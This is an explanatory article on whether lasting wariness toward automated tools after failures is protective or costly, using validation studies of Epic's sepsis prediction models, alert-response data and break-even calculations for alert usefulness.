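# Lasting distrust after AI failures: protective skepticism or costly disuse

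## What distrust after a failure is, and when it pays

Lasting distrust of automation is the wariness people keep toward an automated tool long after they have seen it fail. The tool may be an alarm, a diagnostic program, a driving aid or a chatbot. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about trust in such tools since the 1970s. Much of their work is about the opposite mistakes of relying on a machine too much or too little.

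Distrust is hardest to judge when a tool fails, its users become wary, and they stay wary after the maker improves it. Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are the leading example. Continued wariness may be useful because it keeps people looking for the next failure, or harmful because it deprives them of help from a tool that now works. Which it is depends on how good the tool has become and on what exactly the wary users do.

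### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definitions later studies still use, describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is behavior, meaning whether the user follows the tool's output, checks it, ignores it, or switches the tool off. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to set it up, and a nurse may think poorly of an alarm but answer it because the hospital requires it. Lee and See also consider self-confidence important, because people who rate their own skill highly and the machine's poorly tend to work by hand.

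Parasuraman and Riley named the two opposite mistakes in their 1997 review of how people use automation. Misuse is relying on a tool when its performance does not justify it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting a tool, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. For the question of lasting distrust, disuse should mean only ignoring or abandoning a tool whose use would do more good than harm, so ignoring a useless alarm does not count.

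Complacency is checking an automated tool less than its error rate warrants. It can lead to omission errors, in which the user misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the user follows the tool's wrong advice. Infrequent checking is not always complacent, however. Lee and See mention Moray's proposal that a person who checks a reliable machine only occasionally may be best balancing the effort of checking against the chance of a fault.

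Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do on the task at hand. Lee and See add a second property, temporal specificity, which is how closely a person's trust follows changes in the tool's capability over time. This property matters a good deal for repaired tools. When it is low, trust lags behind changes in capability, so a user may stay wary after a successful repair, or stay confident because they haven't noticed that a good tool has become worse.

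### Checking a tool and abandoning it

Researchers use "distrust" in two senses. Lee and See define it as trust that falls short of the automation's capabilities, which makes distrust a mistake by definition. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, use it for a careful stance that may be fully justified. The wider sense suits the question better because it leaves open whether the wariness is a mistake.

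In that wider sense, distrust can lead to two different behaviors. One doctor who doubts an alert checks the patient's chart, while another dismisses the alert unread. Both may give the same low score on a trust questionnaire. The first doctor spends time checking but still benefits from the correct alerts, whereas the second saves that time but will miss any patient whom only the tool had caught. Neither is likely to treat a healthy patient solely because of an alert, so the two would be hard to tell apart by their commission errors alone.

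*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), an experimental study of people who received faulty advice on classifying images, offers a way to describe the first doctor. It adopts a model from research on organizations that treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can be high on both. The doctor, who uses the tool and double-checks its output, is hard to place on a single scale from distrust to trust. But the study also gives a reason to doubt that wariness reliably leads to useful checking. Participants whom the researchers told to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice did worse at the task than participants given neutral instructions. An instruction is weaker than the memory of a failure, so the result bears only indirectly on people who have experienced one.

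Much of the dispute about lasting distrust comes from confusing two behaviors. People who praise distrust usually have in mind a doctor who checks alerts against the patient's chart, while critics are thinking of one who no longer reads the alerts.

### The protective view

Distrust after a failure might protect people from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Training and instructions also failed to prevent automation bias, which leads to omission and commission errors. Remembering a failure might still help where practice and warnings do not, and there is some evidence that it does. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt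 and Manzey, found that operators who had experienced an alarm's misses were less complacent about the alarm than operators who had only heard that misses might occur, though they made no fewer commission errors.

Another argument is that rejecting a correct answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument about community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer from a chatbot can still rely on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot has added nothing, whereas a worker who accepts a wrong answer may act on it. On this argument, designers should guard against overreliance first. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give overreliance a similar priority for language models in general, but they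 acknowledge that people who avoid a system because of its past errors may miss real benefits.

The argument assumes that falling back on existing care is harmless, which is true only where existing care would have reached the right answer. Otherwise, rejecting the AI harms the patient, and the harm is hard to see because no machine made a mistake.

Paaßen and colleagues go furthest in defending distrust itself, which they think people should sometimes cultivate. They cite psychological experiments in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies are of little help. An automation failure is often such a situation. They also report that, in the same research, distrust made people more likely to disbelieve correct information. Their main argument, however, is about conflicts of interest. In their example, an insurer uses a system that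 estimates a person's risk of future illness and can raise premiums based on the score. The customer has reason to be wary even if independent agencies have certified the system, because the insurer earns more when the estimates are high. Making the system more accurate doesn't remove that reason. But when distrust began with a tool's errors, defending it after a repair requires assuming that the tool will fail again and that its users will be able to catch the failure.

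### The disuse view

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, start from the benefits people give up when they stop using an algorithm after it makes a mistake. They give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug this off, but if a navigation device had made the same mistake, many would be reluctant to use it again in a similar situation. In their experiments, people who saw an algorithm and a human forecaster make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly, even when they had seen it do better overall.

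Dietvorst and colleagues call this aversion costly because algorithms usually forecast better than people. They cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies on human health and behavior in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. People lose by abandoning an algorithm when it is the better forecaster, but a tool that has just failed in a hospital or a cockpit may not be. Calling its users averse requires first showing that it is. The experiments also made participants choose between the model and a human, so nobody could take the model's forecast and then check it. The evidence therefore concerns abandonment and reveals little about a doctor who checks a model's output against the patient's chart.

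Parasuraman and Riley blame the tools more than the users. They say false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers chose an alarm's threshold without considering the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases the tool examines. When a condition is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Users who start ignoring it are right, at least at first, that most of its alarms are false.

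### Matching trust to reliability

Lee and See are the best-known holders of a middle view, that trust should match a tool's capability. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. On this view, wariness after a failure is right only while the tool is bad.

This standard is hard to fault, but it is difficult to apply because users rarely know how reliable the tool is now. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists wrong estimates of the value of the automated and manual options among the causes of both misuse and disuse. Experience corrects these estimates unevenly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked people to rate their trust in an aid after every trial and found that a failure changed the rating more than a success did. Lee and See report that a machine's worst behavior tends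 to set the level of trust, and that an unreliable start leaves trust and reliance lower even after reliability improves.

Telling people that the tool has improved may not be enough. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail: the user's stated belief does not change, it changes in the right direction but too little, or it changes but the user's reliance does not. A hospital that sends its staff the new accuracy figures could encounter any of these, and a trust questionnaire would not detect the last one. Researchers have also not always made clear what appropriate trust means. According to a review cited in *Interacting with fallible AI*, 75% of articles on appropriate trust in AI did not define it.

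### The break-even point

For alerts, at least, simple arithmetic shows how reliable a tool has to be before it deserves a response. The quantity that matters is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of a tool's alerts that are correct. It differs from sensitivity, the share of real cases that the tool flags. Suppose that checking an alert costs C, and that acting on a correct one gains B, both in the same unit. The user pays C every time and gains B only when the alert is correct, so the average result of responding to an alert is

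PPV × B − C

and responding pays when PPV is greater than C/B. That ratio is the break-even point.

In an invented example, checking an alert takes 10 minutes, and acting on a correct one saves 60 minutes of later work, so the break-even PPV is 10/60, or 16.7%. If the tool's PPV is 12%, answering 100 alerts takes 1,000 minutes and saves 12 × 60 = 720, a net loss of 280 minutes. Users are right to ignore this tool. If the maker then raises the PPV to 25%, answering 100 alerts still takes 1,000 minutes but saves 1,500, a net gain of 500. Users who keep ignoring the alerts forgo that gain.

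The change is hard for users to notice because three alerts in four are still false. A skeptical user who checks ten alerts cannot reliably tell whether the tool has improved. The improved tool has about a one-in-four chance of getting at most one of the ten right, and the old tool would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting at least two right.

A change in the base rate can also move a tool above or below the break-even point, even if the tool itself stays the same. Suppose an alarm flags 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without the condition. On a ward where 2% of 1,000 patients have the condition, the alarm flags 18 of the 20 real cases and 98 of the other patients, for a PPV of 15.5%, just under the break-even point. On a ward where 5% have it, the PPV is 32%. Staff would therefore be right to ignore the alarm on the first ward but not on the second. The alarm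 classifies 90% of patients correctly on both wards, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether staff should respond to it. Yang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts the minimum useful reliability at 70%, below which an aid may harm performance. This alarm is well above that minimum but still wastes staff time on the first ward.

The formula is only as accurate as the values used for C and B, and it omits several factors that can reverse the answer. The table changes one assumption in the invented example at a time.

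| Assumption | Break-even PPV | Result of 100 alerts at 12% | Result of 100 alerts at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check costs 10 minutes, a correct alert gains 60 | 16.7% | −280 minutes | +500 minutes |
| The user would have caught half of the correctly flagged cases anyway | 33.3% | −640 minutes | −250 minutes |
| A check costs 20 minutes | 33.3% | −1,280 minutes | −500 minutes |
| A correct alert gains 600 minutes | 1.7% | +6,200 minutes | +14,000 minutes |

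Cases that the user would have caught anyway matter most when the user is skilled, because there are more of them. An alert about a patient the doctor is already treating is correct and counts toward the PPV, but it adds little or nothing. So an improved tool can have a respectable PPV and still produce alerts that are not worth answering, if the correct ones come late or concern obvious cases.

When a missed case can kill, by contrast, B is so large that a tool's alerts may be worth answering even if nearly all of them are false, and users' irritation is a poor guide to the tool's value. False alerts can also do harm when the check doesn't catch the mistake and a healthy patient is treated. If each false alert does an average harm of H, the break-even point rises from C/B to (C + H)/(B + H). In the first row of the table, an average harm equal to 5 minutes would raise it from 16.7% to 23.1%.

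The attention that a check takes from other work is harder to include in the calculation. A ten-minute check has the same C on paper whether the hour is quiet or another patient is getting worse. The burden of an alert also depends on how many others there are, since staff are more tired by the fiftieth interruption of a shift than at the first.

PPV also covers only the cases where the tool raises an alert, while the protective view is largely about those where it raises no alert. On the first of the two imagined wards, the alarm flags 116 patients and does not flag the other 884, of whom 2 have the condition. A wary doctor who checked all 884 at 10 minutes each would spend over 147 hours to find those 2. That kind of vigilance makes sense only if a check takes very little time, a missed case is very serious, or the doctor has some other sign of where to look.

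All these calculations depend on how well the tool performs now, but a user who has stopped using it gets no new evidence about that. This is why Lee and See think trust in an unused tool is unlikely to grow.

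## The first Epic sepsis model and the clinicians who ignored it

Sepsis stops organs from working properly. *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Cheney) cites official figures of at least 1.7 million cases and about 270,000 deaths a year among American adults. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances. Epic (2019), which made the sepsis model, cites research in which the risk of dying rose by 4% with each hour without treatment. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors often cannot be sure a patient has sepsis until later. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) warns that rushing emergency doctors leads to misdiagnoses and unneeded antibiotics.

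### How the model scored patients

Epic's first sepsis model ran inside the company's electronic record software, which more than half of American hospitals use. The University of Michigan's hospital was scoring its patients with the model by October 2018. The model is a penalized logistic regression, a formula that multiplies facts about a patient by weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, so the formula is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the company had settled on 50 variables, including lab results, vital signs, past hospital visits and medication orders.

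The software recalculated the score every 15 or 20 minutes and raised an alert when the score reached a threshold that each hospital set for itself. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

Training a sepsis model requires deciding which past patients had sepsis and when it began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified the patients from billing records and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that this trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

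### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The study measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random hospitalization with sepsis above a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

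At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It correctly flagged the other 843, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

These are alerts that the model would have raised. Clinicians never saw them, because the researchers left out hospitalizations in which staff could have received live alerts. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts could have helped, because they were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The other 660 were nuisance alerts, which met the tool's rule but would not have given clinicians information they needed. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in all, or 38 for each of those 183 patients. Over the ten and a half months of the study, that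 is about 22 newly flagged hospitalizations a day and four useful alerts a week.

The 183 patients were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, so the model must have identified more than 7% of those whom clinicians missed. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, mistakenly reported the 7% as the model's share of the missed patients.

Staff could learn almost as little from the absence of an alert. Sepsis occurred in 1,709 (5.4%) of the 31,484 hospitalizations that the model did not flag, compared with 6.6% of all hospitalizations. A doctor reassured by the lack of an alert would have made the omission error that defenders of distrust worry about.

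### Why the scores came too late

A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), explains why so many correct alerts were useless. It measured the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospitalizations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. It did this three times, each time counting only the scores from a shorter part of the stay. The shortest part ended when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which suggests that someone already suspected sepsis.

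| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered any of these tests or treatments | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model did about as well as picking patients at random. Its PPV of 5% was roughly the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so at a sensitivity of 20% it flagged about a fifth of patients to find a fifth of the cases.

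The likely reason is that the model's inputs included what clinicians did. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the orders enter the record, the score rises and the alert appears. The alert is correct, but the doctor already suspects sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria. Blood culture orders mattered most, since the AUROC fell to 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues removed only the scores that came after a blood culture order. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

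That is only part of the explanation. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop therefore came from how little anyone had recorded about the patients that early, which would hamper any model. The test may also have been a little harsh, because it used each patient's highest score, and a patient for whom nobody ordered these tests or treatments could keep collecting scores until discharge. Still, neither point makes the early alerts more useful to a nurse.

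### What the clinicians did

Michigan turned the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked that complaint against the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. They applied a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

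In the third week before the first COVID-19 case, the model generated 953 alerts a day across the 24 hospitals. In the third week after it, the model generated 1,363 a day, a 43% increase, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The nurses were therefore right about the volume of alerts, but the study did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. The hospitals had canceled elective surgery and their remaining patients were sicker, so perhaps an unchanged model should have produced more alerts.

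The pause came more than a year before the validation was published, so the nurses had no published positive predictive value and could judge the model only by the alerts they had been answering.

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. He credits the figure to Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. But that study compared six scores for general deterioration (death on a ward or transfer to intensive care) at the Yale New Haven hospitals, and the sepsis model was not one of them.

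The 13% appears to come from a webinar. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health who co-authored the Edelson study. Johnson showed that the sepsis model had fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, and that staff had acknowledged 13% of the alerts. That is about 460 alerts a day, with around 60 acknowledged.

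The figure should be treated with caution, partly because AgileMD, which Edelson co-founded, sells eCART, the rival tool that Yale adopted. The recap also does not define "acknowledged" or give the version of the model. An alert might well count among the 87% if a nurse read it, saw that the patient was already on antibiotics and moved on without clicking. The recap contrasts the 13% with eCART, for which nurses completed a screening step for over 90% of elevated scores, but Yale had built a workflow around eCART and was tracking compliance. The 13% is decent evidence that staff did not engage with most of the alerts, but weak evidence of how many patients they failed to check. It does not show whether they distrusted the model or were simply too busy.

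### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan validation as soon as it came out. In a statement Jercich quotes, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but attending physicians and nurses need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

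The company's claim about the 183 is fair, but it left out that there would have been 38 alerts for each of them. Its argument about thresholds is weaker. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic recommended. A higher one would have reduced the false alerts, and CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) gives figures from Epic in which the PPV rises from 16% to 50% as the threshold on predicted risk goes from 4% to 40%. But the model was already missing two thirds of sepsis cases at a threshold of 6, and it would have missed more at a higher one. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

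Results from Houston suggest that the lateness of the alerts was a bigger problem than their number. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two county emergency departments that ran the first version throughout 2023, after Epic had released a replacement. The alert threshold was again 6. Only 5% of visits produced an alert, and 31% of those alerts concerned patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay, a much better PPV than Michigan's. But half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. When the researchers counted only sepsis that began within six hours after the alert, the PPV fell to 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%.

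The company's point about local preparation has better support. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One hospital system that prepared carefully got good results.

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, first ran the software for nine months without showing its alerts to anyone. Tarabichi, who helped lead the project, reports that at a threshold of 5 the model flagged 1,644 emergency visits, 27% of which involved sepsis. Slightly more than half of the alerts came before the patient received antibiotics, so they could have allowed earlier treatment. The team then standardized the emergency department's sepsis treatment and had each alert notify a pharmacist and appear on the department's tracking board.

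From August to December 2019, MetroHealth tested the arrangement in a randomized trial. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared 285 patients whose alerts staff could see with 313 whose alerts stayed hidden. Patients with visible alerts received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, against 3.0 hours for those with hidden alerts. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, against 22.5. Antibiotic use did not differ between the groups. Within 28 days, 6.0% of patients with visible alerts and 9.9% of those with hidden alerts had died, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

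The MetroHealth trial is much stronger evidence than the success stories Epic promoted earlier, such as a 20% fall in sepsis deaths since 2015 at Lee Health in Florida. Such comparisons over time have no control group, and Tarabichi points out that recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over the years anyway. But the trial ended early, which tends to exaggerate effects, and no group had the alert without the pharmacist, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the model.

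It also supports only half of Epic's reply. MetroHealth did test and adapt the model locally, but its threshold was lower than Michigan's, not higher. Tarabichi attributes the better results to using the model only in the emergency department, to a different definition of sepsis, and above all to measuring what the alert added to existing care. An alert can still speed up treatment in the emergency department, where many patients have not yet been treated, but it often helps less once a patient is on a ward.

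### Whether ignoring the alerts was sound

Staff on Michigan's wards showed sound judgment in ignoring the alerts, but the low PPV alone doesn't show this, because when a correct alert might save a life, alerts can be worth checking even if very few are correct. Suppose that each check takes 10 minutes, that an untreated patient has a 10% risk of dying, and that a useful alert brings treatment forward by one hour. On Epic's figure of 4% an hour, that lowers the patient's risk by about 0.4 percentage points, so preventing one death takes 250 useful alerts. At 38 checks per useful alert, that comes to about 1,600 hours of work, or most of a nurse's working year, which many hospitals would consider worthwhile to save a life.

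Clinicians were justified in ignoring the alerts because the alerts did not direct their work to the right patients. Before clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, a flagged patient at Michigan was no more likely to develop it than anyone else on the ward. Clinicians would have found about as many cases by spending the same 1,600 hours on patients chosen at random, and probably more by spending them on patients a nurse was already worried about. Dismissing the alerts was safe only because the staff kept looking for sepsis themselves, as their early orders in most cases show.

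Clinicians did ignore some correct alerts. At Michigan's rate, ignoring every alert for ten and a half months would have delayed treatment for at most the 183 patients. On the assumptions above, that would have caused about one death if each alert had saved an hour, and about four if each had saved six. The true number is unknown, since neither the account of Michigan's pause nor Yale's count of unacknowledged alerts includes patient outcomes. Ignoring alerts would have been a mistake at MetroHealth, where it would have delayed treatment by about 40 minutes for a typical flagged patient, and staff would have had no way of noticing the delay.

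## The replacement sepsis models and whether distrust is still warranted

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a weighted sum of facts about the patient. The second, released in 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Such a model can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses, such as a fast heart rate being a stronger sign of sepsis in a patient with a fever than in one who has just had surgery. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the second version uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidate variables.

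Epic also changed what the model learns to predict. It trained the first version on billing records and the time a clinician intervened, and the second on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that using antibiotics as a predictor contributed to the first version's poor results, and they say the second addresses earlier methodological problems. A hospital can now also tune the model on its own past patients before switching it on. But Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed is still recorded as not having it.

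### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned version 2 beforehand. Staff saw alerts from version 2 while version 1 kept scoring patients in the background. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the visits and stays. To compare the models fairly, the researchers set each model's threshold at each site so that it flagged 60% of the sepsis cases before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

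Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Its PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14%. It also performed well on the kind of test that had shown version 1's weaknesses. When the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell slightly, to 0.80–0.90. The typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders.

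However, the improvement varied by site. The old version ranked patients slightly better at its best site than the new version did at its worst, so clinicians can't judge their own alerts by the version number alone. Michigan got the weakest results from version 2, with a PPV of 13%, compared with 12% for version 1. A nurse there who judged the model by its share of false alerts could reasonably conclude that nothing had changed.

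The two Michigan studies covered different patients, and sepsis was rarer in the newer one (4% against 7%), which makes a given positive predictive value harder to reach. Version 2 of the model flagged about 19% of patients, almost the same share as version 1, but it caught 60% of the sepsis cases it scored, compared with 33% for version 1. Most of the gain was in cases the old model would have missed, so a clinician who looked only at alerts would not see it.

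The absence of an alert still gives little reassurance. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour for patients who have no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model had produced a usable score. At the other sites, 10% to 20% did. At the thresholds used, the model flagged 60% of the remaining cases, or 42% to 54% of all sepsis cases. Staff would have recognized many of the cases it didn't flag on arrival, but a doctor who stopped looking for sepsis because no alert had appeared would still miss some.

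The live alerts may have made version 2 look somewhat better than it is. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the patient becomes more likely to count as a correctly predicted case. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. The study did not test whether patients got treatment sooner or were less likely to die.

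### Counting patients and counting predictions

Tuttle and colleagues examined the same model at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston and showed how much its apparent accuracy depends on what one counts. Their data covered 31,951 hospitalizations between August and October 2024, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The hospitals had not tuned the model, and staff could not see its scores.

The usual method counts each hospitalization once. The researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The model's AUROC was 0.86. At the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, it flagged 62% of the sepsis cases with a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

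The other method counts predictions. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the results. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, using a 12-hour window, and found that it would take 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis. The table shows both sets of results.

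| Health system | AUROC per patient | PPV per patient | AUROC per prediction | PPV per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 0.75 | 3% |
| OHSU | 0.85 | 26% | 0.81 | 4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 0.84 | 5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 0.85 | 5% |
| Tufts | 0.86 | 14.5% | 0.62 | 4% |

Counting by patient overstates the model's accuracy in two ways. First, suppose a patient sets off false alerts on Monday and Tuesday and develops sepsis on Friday, shortly after another alert. The per-patient count records one success and discards the earlier alerts, although nobody could have known on Monday that sepsis would follow. Second, half of the Tufts patients without sepsis had left within about five hours, whereas the median stay for those with sepsis was almost seven days. Many patients without sepsis therefore had little time to set off a false alert. They are easy to tell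 apart from very sick patients, but by the second day they have gone, and the model has to rank sick patients against one another.

The Tufts AUROC per prediction is far below those at the other four systems. Tuning is one likely reason, because Tuttle and colleagues cite another study in which a locally trained version reached 0.84 per prediction. Tufts also averaged hour by hour, which mostly compares patients at the same point in their stay and is a harder test than pooling all the scores. A hospital that installs version 2 without tuning it would probably get a result closer to that at Tufts.

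Counting predictions is closer to what a clinician experiences on a shift, because alerts arrive one at a time and the nurse has to decide about each without knowing whether or when sepsis will follow. But when a hospital uses the score to put a patient on a watchlist once per stay, counting by patient is the better guide.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce alert fatigue. At Tufts, muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one lowered the AUROC per prediction to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early, which then mutes the later, useful one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting, which greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation, though the PPV stayed low. Because muting can remove much of the tool's value, hospitals that rely on muting should measure accuracy with it switched on.

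### Whether version 2's alerts are worth answering

The break-even PPV for version 2 uses the same assumptions as before. A check takes 10 minutes, and a correct alert brings treatment forward by an hour, which lowers the patient's risk of dying by 0.4 percentage points. If the hospital would also spend 2,000 hours of staff time, about one working year, to prevent a death, then a correct alert is worth 0.4% of 2,000 hours, or 480 minutes. The break-even PPV is then 10/480, or 2.1%, and every PPV in the table is higher.

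This assumes that every correct alert arrives before clinicians have acted. At Michigan, only 22% of the first version's correct alerts could have helped. If the same were true of version 2, the average correct alert would be worth about 104 minutes and the break-even PPV would be 9.6%. The PPVs per patient would still be above that, but the PPVs per prediction would be well below it. At a PPV of 4%, alerts would be worth answering only if a little over half of the correct ones came in time. Version 2 probably does better than 22%, since its accuracy hardly fell when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians' first orders.

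Repeat alerts complicate the calculation. A nurse who examined a patient an hour ago may need only a minute to deal with the next alert, so ten minutes is too high an estimate. But she also learns little from a second correct alert about the same patient.

The strongest reason to stop ignoring the alerts, which doesn't depend on these assumptions, is that the patients version 2 flagged had 3 to 11 times their site's average rate of sepsis. At Michigan, the patients version 1 flagged before clinicians suspected sepsis were no more likely to develop it than other patients. Where a hospital has tuned version 2 and obtained similar results, dismissing its alerts unread is probably disuse. Checking the patient before starting treatment is still sensible, because at least 74% of flagged patients do not have sepsis.

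Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, three years after the replacement came out and four years after the Michigan validation, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2. Where the original is still in use, the wariness that clinicians learned from it may still be right, and it would be a mistake to trust its alerts because Epic has fixed the model elsewhere. A nurse who changes jobs may go from one version to the other without knowing it.

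### TREWS and the Northwest London alert

An accurate model does not necessarily help patients, and few researchers have checked whether these models do. A review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured the alerts' effects on care or patients. One was a randomized trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care.

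Another of the three concerned the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and Bayesian Health sells. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS was trained on five years of records from three hospitals and accounts for chronic illnesses that can look like sepsis. Over two years at five hospitals, it produced 31,591 alerts. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 73% within three hours. Most such systems have reported response rates of 6% to 45%, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

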